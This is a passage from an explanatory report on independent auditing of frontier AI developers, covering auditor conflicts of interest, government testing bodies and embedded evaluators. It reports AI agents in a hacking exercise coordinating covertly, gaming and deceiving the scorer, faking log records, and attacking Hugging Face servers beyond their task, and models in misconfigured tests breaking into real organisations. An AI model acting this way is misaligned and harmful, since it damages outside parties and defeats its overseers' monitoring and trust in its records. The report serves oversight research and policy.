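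Accounting firms also have conflicts of interest. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Claude to its 470,000 employees. A firm that sells or depends on a developer's product has a reason to want the developer to pass the audit. The firm would also be a customer, so its audit would not count as third-party under the ISO/IEC definitions.

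Specialist evaluation companies know much more about models. The Malackowskis object that such companies test models but don't usually certify that an organisation follows its rules, and that many have research relationships with the developers. They say Illinois forbids these relationships, but the provision they describe bars shared financial interests, which a joint research paper doesn't necessarily create. The more basic problem is size, because a company with thirty employees and four possible customers can't easily risk upsetting any of them.

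Non-profits don't have shareholders, and some refuse developers' money, but they still need funding to pay their staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Donors can have interests too. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known funders of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A non-profit should disclose connections like this as carefully as a company discloses its fees.

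Rival developers have the skills and computing power to audit each other's models, and a strong incentive to find faults. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini seemed at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models made fewer errors than its own in one test of factual accuracy because they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

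These results are fair, and each company learned something from tests it hadn't designed. But the models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have stopped their launch. Neither company would want to show a competitor its training records, and two companies that test each other every year could agree not to be too harsh. Rivals are probably most useful as a source of extra tests.

No single candidate has all the skills an audit may need. Jefferson Public Radio's article cites guidelines under which an evaluation may need to cover subjects such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting. For the June system, an accounting firm could check the approval records, a specialist company could try to break the filters, and SecureBio could test for biological dangers. The developer shouldn't choose all three,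 because the firm in charge would then have the same reason to pick agreeable partners.

### When the auditor's test causes the harm

An auditor can be independent without being competent. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests run with Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. It also reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

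A hacking test should take place on a sealed network with imitation targets. If the network isn't fully sealed, a model told to break in may attack a real company, and a more capable model would do more damage. Auditors therefore need to be good at containing models as well as at bringing out their abilities, but clients have mostly hired evaluators for the second skill. Developers' own tests can fail too, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack, so excluding outside auditors would not be enough to prevent such failures.

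Suppose a specialist company testing the June system misconfigures its network, and the model destroys the appointment records of a hospital that never agreed to the test. The hospital could blame the auditor, who built the network, or the developer, who supplied a model with its safeguards switched off. If the auditor earned $500,000 and the damage comes to $20 million, the auditor probably can't pay.

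Such an accident also damages the auditor's independence. The auditor and the developer now share an interest in keeping it quiet, and if the auditor investigates the cause, it is reviewing its own work. Somebody else should investigate, and the contract signed before testing begins should require this.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours to protect people who audit in good faith, provided that they follow established best practices and that victims still have a remedy. For hacking tests, the conditions could include a second team's check that the network is sealed, a record of all outgoing traffic, and enough insurance to compensate any outsiders who are harmed. This would raise the price of an audit and might drive out some small evaluators, but that seems better than making the public bear the risk without compensation.

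### Changing who pays and who chooses

Pooled funding is the most popular remedy. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to contribute too. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling.

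Paying auditors from a pooled fund means that none of them depends on a single developer for income. But the Forum's members are the developers, and if they controlled the fund, an auditor who was hard on all of them could lose all its income at once. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no single funder should be essential to an evaluator and that companies should have no seats on its board. Even if the pool were well run, a developer could still refuse to give an evaluator access.

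Assignment by a third body has the best supporting evidence, which comes from Gujarat. The body would keep a list of qualified auditors, choose one for each developer, and set the fee. A developer could object to a real conflict of interest, such as an auditor who also works for its main rival, but not to an auditor's reputation for being difficult. The developer would also have to give the chosen auditor access, because otherwise it could reject an auditor by refusing access. An industry body could start this by agreement, but a developer could withdraw as soon as it was assigned an auditor it disliked.

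Limits on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client are harder to apply. Under the accountants' code, extra safeguards begin when one large public client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and the firm must eventually give up the client if this continues. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there are fewer than seven companies at the front of the field. Accounting firms could meet the limit easily but most specialists couldn't, so a strict rule would favour the candidates who know least about models. A limit that starts at 50% and tightens as the market grows would be more practical.

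Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These would reduce the problems of familiarity between auditors and developers and of testers hoping for a job offer. But few people have the right skills, and a two-year ban might deter the best of them from ever working for an auditor. A shorter ban only on auditing a former employer, or on joining a company one has just audited, would deter fewer people and still cover the worst cases.

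The last remedy is already in use. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, says it follows it by accepting no funding that depends on results, choosing its own methods, controlling its own analysis, and saying publicly when its access was too limited. Developers may see a report in advance to identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio does remove something, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

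These are good rules, and they directly address the softened report. An evaluator who has publicly promised to disclose poor access will find it harder to keep quiet about it. But evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and as SecureBio applies it, the developer can still choose and pay the evaluator and decide whether to invite it back. In a letter in autumn 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators went further and asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If three groups examine the June system and one report is much milder than the other two, readers can at least ask why.

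If only one change were possible, it should probably be to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The Gujarat plants still pay for their audits today, and a developer could safely do the same if someone else chose the auditor.

### The people who recommend auditing

Many of the people who argue for outside audits work for organisations that would perform them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions among its co-authors, although it says that being listed doesn't mean an author, or their employer, endorses every claim. The Malackowskis, who want a new profession of AI auditors, run a company that sells AI assurance. SecureBio asks readers to judge it by a standard that it helped write.

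Developers have the opposite interest. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves its members room to decide when it is appropriate. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends how evaluators should design their evaluations, although OpenAI is one of the companies they examine.

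This doesn't make any of them wrong. Few people understand these tests without having worked for a developer or an evaluator, and the debate would be much worse informed without them. Their advice deserves the most caution where it affects their own income, such as on how many audits the world needs and who is qualified to do them. For example, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general. They also say it is the best that evaluators can currently offer, so some of the co-authors' employers could already sell it.

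## Should a government body run the audit?

A public laboratory that tests language models does not depend on clients for work. If the government paid the $500,000 for an audit of the hypothetical June system, the testers would not lose their next contract for writing a damning report.

Government testers can also use classified information. Suppose the June model writes instructions for building a nuclear weapon. To judge whether they would work, somebody has to compare them with real designs, which most private auditors cannot legally see. An intelligence agency may also know about unpublished software flaws that foreign hackers are exploiting.

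Governments also have the legal power to forbid a launch or order a company to withdraw a model already on sale. A private auditor can refuse to sign a certificate, but the developer can launch without one unless a law forbids it.

All this matters little if the government has too few skilled testers or won't let them report what they find. The British and American testing bodies have fared very differently in these respects.

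### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's main office for overseeing the most advanced models. It has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It therefore needs a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, as a private evaluator does.

Developers do give government testers access to their models. AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found, as does OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. Transformer notes that neither card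 lists any found by the American testers.

A list of faults is better evidence of a serious test than a statement that a government body took part, and it gives the developer something to repair. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company reproduces and ranks newly found jailbreaks, fixes them, and adds them to its regular tests. But the developer decides when a repair is good enough, and AISI can't delay the launch to check.

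AISI also publishes findings that developers would probably rather not see published. In September 2026, it reported that during simulated hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise.

Some of AISI's influence comes from its staff's other connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. A developer that ignored a serious warning would know that the prime minister might soon hear about it. This gives AISI leverage, but it could disappear with a change of staff or government.

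### The American testers

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024, so all five major American developers were now taking part.

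By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, as well as testing after release, which matters because a deployed system keeps changing.

CAISI is small, though. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy at most ten audits at their second assurance level, with nothing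 left for other work.

Neither the federal government nor the developers have to act on CAISI's findings. In 2026, people outside CAISI made the important decisions about releases.

### A voluntary order with secret tests

On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to vet new models before release. Under one option, intelligence and cybersecurity officials would oversee the review, but a bad result wouldn't necessarily stop a release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also wanted testers from outside the intelligence agencies, who would look at dangers such as loss of privacy as well as threats to national security.

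President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. The earlier draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model before release, while the final order gives it up to 30, as TechTarget notes.

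*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above it. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

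The classified tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model could score below the threshold and still be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon. CAISI tests for that danger separately.

Thirty days is longer than many outside testers get, but a small staff would struggle to keep up. Anthropic announced four models between July and September. Government reviews of 30 days each would have added up to 120 days in a 92-day quarter, for just one developer out of five, so several teams would have had to work at once.

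### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong filters for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring foreign nationals from using either. The government relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than on the new executive order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

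Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same thing on older and weaker models. All of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so the technique apparently gave attackers nothing new.

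The government may have had better reasons than this suggests. Officials had a report from another large company's researchers about a model that had been public for three days, and it can be sensible to switch a system off before investigating. But Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the concern, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's account.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the public learned CAISI's opinion from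 Anthropic, the company it had tested.

CAISI seems to have had little say in the suspension. It apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is right, better tests would have had little effect on the decision.

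Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. With such a scale, the company and the government could have judged the technique by the same criteria, even if they still disagreed. But a public body should probably approve the final version, because otherwise the companies would write the rule for when the government may withdraw their products.

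### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. At the government's request, it gave access to only around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies' participation, whereas OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission for each customer or only had to give notice.

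OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming the normal process, because it kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer networks. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers.

The restriction lasted 13 days. The White House reportedly cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, and the public release was set for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). METR, which has no power over OpenAI, published its results for the same model and explained why it didn't trust them. The government could delay the release, but it had not yet explained how its review worked.

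A former White House adviser argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice, with requirements that not even the administration knew. The essay carries a note that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views. The adviser also predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared both companies' models within weeks. The complaint about unknown requirements is still fair, because a developer can't design safeguards to meet a rule it hasn't seen.

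Delay also has drawbacks. A developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Hyperdimensional adds that developers need large-scale public use to find out which safeguards are too strict. This is a good argument for gradual release, but a weaker one for releasing a model whose worst failures could be catastrophic.

### Could outsiders check the reviews?

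| Review | Published criteria | What outsiders could check | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None given in the letter | Anthropic's account and its comparison with other models | 19 days offline, then a return with a stricter filter |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Process not yet explained | OpenAI's own reports and METR's separate tests | About 20 companies for 13 days, then general release |
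| Framework under the June order | Classified tests; framework still unpublished on 10 September | The text of the order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. These reasons don't apply to the list of dangers the tests cover, or to the procedure for challenging a decision.

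American car safety tests are much more open. According to the Associated Press, government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A manufacturer or a university can examine the data and dispute the conclusion.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The government hasn't published criteria for becoming a trusted partner either, so a hospital software company that wants early access can't tell whether it qualifies.

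The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while government agencies still make the final decision. The government funds these centres, but outside institutions run them. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

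This would add a second opinion without revealing the tests. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres and already pays them for other work. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract, just as a private auditor worries about upsetting a developer.

### Political pressure on the testers

CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, after four days in the job. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to become director. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

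Reports differ on how much work CAISI could do in the meantime. Hyperdimensional cites reports that for much of the crisis its staff were under a stop-work order and couldn't communicate with other agencies. In July, Transformer's two sources said CAISI was still testing models. Both accounts could be true if they describe different weeks or projects.

By October the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the administration had recently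 asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury CAISSI findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. AISI has close political ties too, since one of its leaders advises the prime minister, but it still publishes unwelcome findings. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered with its findings.

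Governments have their own interests in the companies they test. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. No evidence shows that this dispute caused the suspension of Fable 5, and the government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. But the dispute still gives the government a conflict of interest, and an accountant in court against a client would not be allowed to audit that client.

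The pressure can also favour the developers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had approved Fable 5, he said the work would strengthen American leadership in AI. A department that promotes an industry has a reason to find its products safe, though it also has a reason to refuse everything if it has just been blamed for missing a danger.

### Private tests and public refusals

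Brundage and colleagues want private companies and non-profits to do most of the auditing, largely because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise and staff or to adapt quickly enough. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with the government giving final approval to its standards. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy.

The American experience supports part of this argument. With several accredited auditors, dismissing one director would not disrupt all the country's testing, and an official would find it harder to suppress a finding he disliked. But the body overseeing the auditors could punish only them. If the June system failed its audit and the developer wanted to sell it anyway, somebody with legal authority would have to stop the sale.

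Anthropic objected to the suspension, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The testing and the power to refuse a release can therefore belong to different bodies. For the June system, private auditors could test for most dangers against published criteria, and a public laboratory could run the classified nuclear and hacking tests. Both would send full reports to a regulator, which could refuse the release but couldn't edit the reports. The regulator would have to give written reasons and publish a summary, and the developer could appeal to a court.

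This plan still needs a rule for when the regulator has not decided within 30 days. If the developer could then launch automatically, a dangerous model might be released because three reviewers were ill. Requiring the developer to wait indefinitely would let the regulator block a model by never deciding. A single 30-day extension, with a published reason, seems a tolerable compromise, but only if the regulator has enough staff to rarely need it.

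## Do evaluators working inside the company do better?

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but sits in the developer's offices, uses its computers and talks to its staff. This arrangement is meant to combine an internal auditor's access with an outsider's freedom to publish bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI both hosted embedded evaluators in 2026, so there is now a little evidence on whether the arrangement works.

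### Why testing the finished model comes too late

The developer's staff may have been using a model for weeks before its pre-release audit starts. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so pre-release testing alone is an inadequate way to manage the risk. UK AISI similarly suggests testing at intervals through a model's life, including whenever a model in training outperforms the best existing one on general benchmarks.

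An auditor also can't learn much from a finished model about how it came to behave as it does. Suppose that in March a checkpoint of the hypothetical developer's model cheats in 8% of its graded programming exercises. The developer starts penalising the cheating that its monitor detects, and by June the monitor flags only 0.1% of exercises. An auditor who sees only the June checkpoint can't tell whether the model learned to stop cheating or learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. An evaluator inside the company could read the exercises and check both checkpoints with a second monitor that wasn't used in training.

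Outsiders sometimes get earlier versions of a model. OpenAI, for example, has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But testing a checkpoint for a few days is very different from following the training that produced it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others an unreleased model that the company calls its "highly-persistent internal model". Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist.

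Some of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw did not provide access. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal server. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages by creating folders in the server's cache. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the folders as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

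The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, and could have cheated successfully by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the flag improperly, so they tried to fool it. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, such as replacing a target program with an easier one or tampering with the logs. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own exercises to collect information for the rest.

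On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped the company's servers held records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. Early the next day, one found that uploading a malicious dataset made a server leak unrelated data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's machines. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, although these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

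A pre-release audit could hardly have prevented this. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, twelve days before the message board appeared, and the other model was for internal use. Earlier incidents had occurred during training, and an evaluator following the training might have seen them and asked whether the agents' network was properly sealed, though OpenAI's own staff had the same chance.

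### Six days on site

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI then invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more data. On the last visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' plan, was the name of an agent. If they had published after the first visit, they would presumably have got this wrong.

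The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts. At one hour each, three people working 40-hour weeks would have needed about eleven weeks to read them all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence on a small scale, faking records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

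OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The earlier training incidents, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

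They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their admission is better evidence than any critic has offered that dependence on access influences what evaluators write.

The investigation covers what the agents did in detail, but it covers much less of how their training made them willing to do it. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, including how training and deployment produced the agents' motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. They would need the training records that the July investigation left out.

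### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can learn. But it argues that understanding how scheming emerges also takes expertise that building products doesn't require. An outside group can develop that expertise once and use it at several developers. It can also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion, so a developer that claims it never rewarded deception could show Apollo the training data without revealing it to competitors.

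In November 2026, Apollo agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models. They concern subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. As Mowshowitz quotes them, the claims are that:

- training did not give the models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

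Apollo will publish one report on the training incentives and a second on the other three claims. Each report will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

One clear case of attempted sabotage inside OpenAI would refute the claim that no model has tried it, but confirming that something never happened is harder. If Apollo read 3,000 exercises chosen at random from a training run of 5 million and found none that rewarded deception, the whole run could still contain as many as about 5,000 such exercises (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three).

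The claims also depend on each other. A record of internal use that shows no attempted subversion is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected an attempt, so Apollo has to find out how well the monitors work before relying on their records.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

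Anthropic worries that evaluators could leak details of the architecture, since they may also work with other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details when there is a strong enough reason, after internal approval. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

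METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

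METR's team is in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like those in the top tier, can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The approval requirement is in tension with SecureBio's own rule that a developer can't remove a result because it looks bad. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

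Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture clearly doesn't meet that standard. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its risk assessments.

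### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had first tried a smaller arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, which the public saw only as a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

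OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitoring.

Transluce, an AI research laboratory, will study the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training and look for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models' internal activity, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. It isn't an audit, though it may be very useful.

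The table compares the three arrangements that most resemble audits.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of internal risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
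| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | First phase covers the one run |
| Choice of questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | Four agreed claims | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Two reports | OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over full reports |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute them | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information; evaluators may disclose major redactions |
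| Payment and financial ties | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of models | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest in the company | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of models |

The entries on publication and redaction for METR at OpenAI come from the company's general statements in October, before it signed the agreements. The entry on Apollo Research's financial ties describes the organization's standing rule for all its evaluations.

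### How much can OpenAI hold back?

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Apollo's announcement supports this objection on access. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

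But OpenAI can't suppress an Apollo finding just because it is unfavourable. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and how well readers can judge them.

The tightest restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored 200 alerts from the monitoring system. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo can't see the logs, Apollo can report only that the company declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions. The engineer would also have to speak up at a company that recently dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say their contact with outside evaluators was the reason.

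METR had proposed a better rule in October, before OpenAI signed with Apollo. METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. An interview is much less useful if the company chooses who is interviewed and can stop the evaluator from repeating what that person said.

The terms have improved quickly, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. Within six weeks, METR had the right to publish its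 work at Anthropic without a veto, and Apollo had the right to explain redactions in its work at OpenAI, which the summer's evaluators had lacked.

### Can six people examine a whole laboratory?

After Anthropic's announcement, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, while also trying to design its own tests. His concern seems reasonable, since the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's incident covered only about a week.

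Six people don't have to read everything if the company's own safety staff go through it first. The evaluators can take random samples, follow up on anything odd and let AI agents search the rest, as long as they check how much the agents miss. A small team can also find serious faults. One METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring over three weeks in early 2026, and the two researchers at OpenAI did the same that summer.

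These successes only partly answer Krell's objection, because even six people can't show that a monitoring system has no holes beyond those they find. METR's team also won't cover every danger, so Anthropic still needs SecureBio or a similar group to examine biological risks. Krell calls six researchers a pilot and wants the team to grow as models become more capable, which seems sensible.

### Loyalty, leaks and permission

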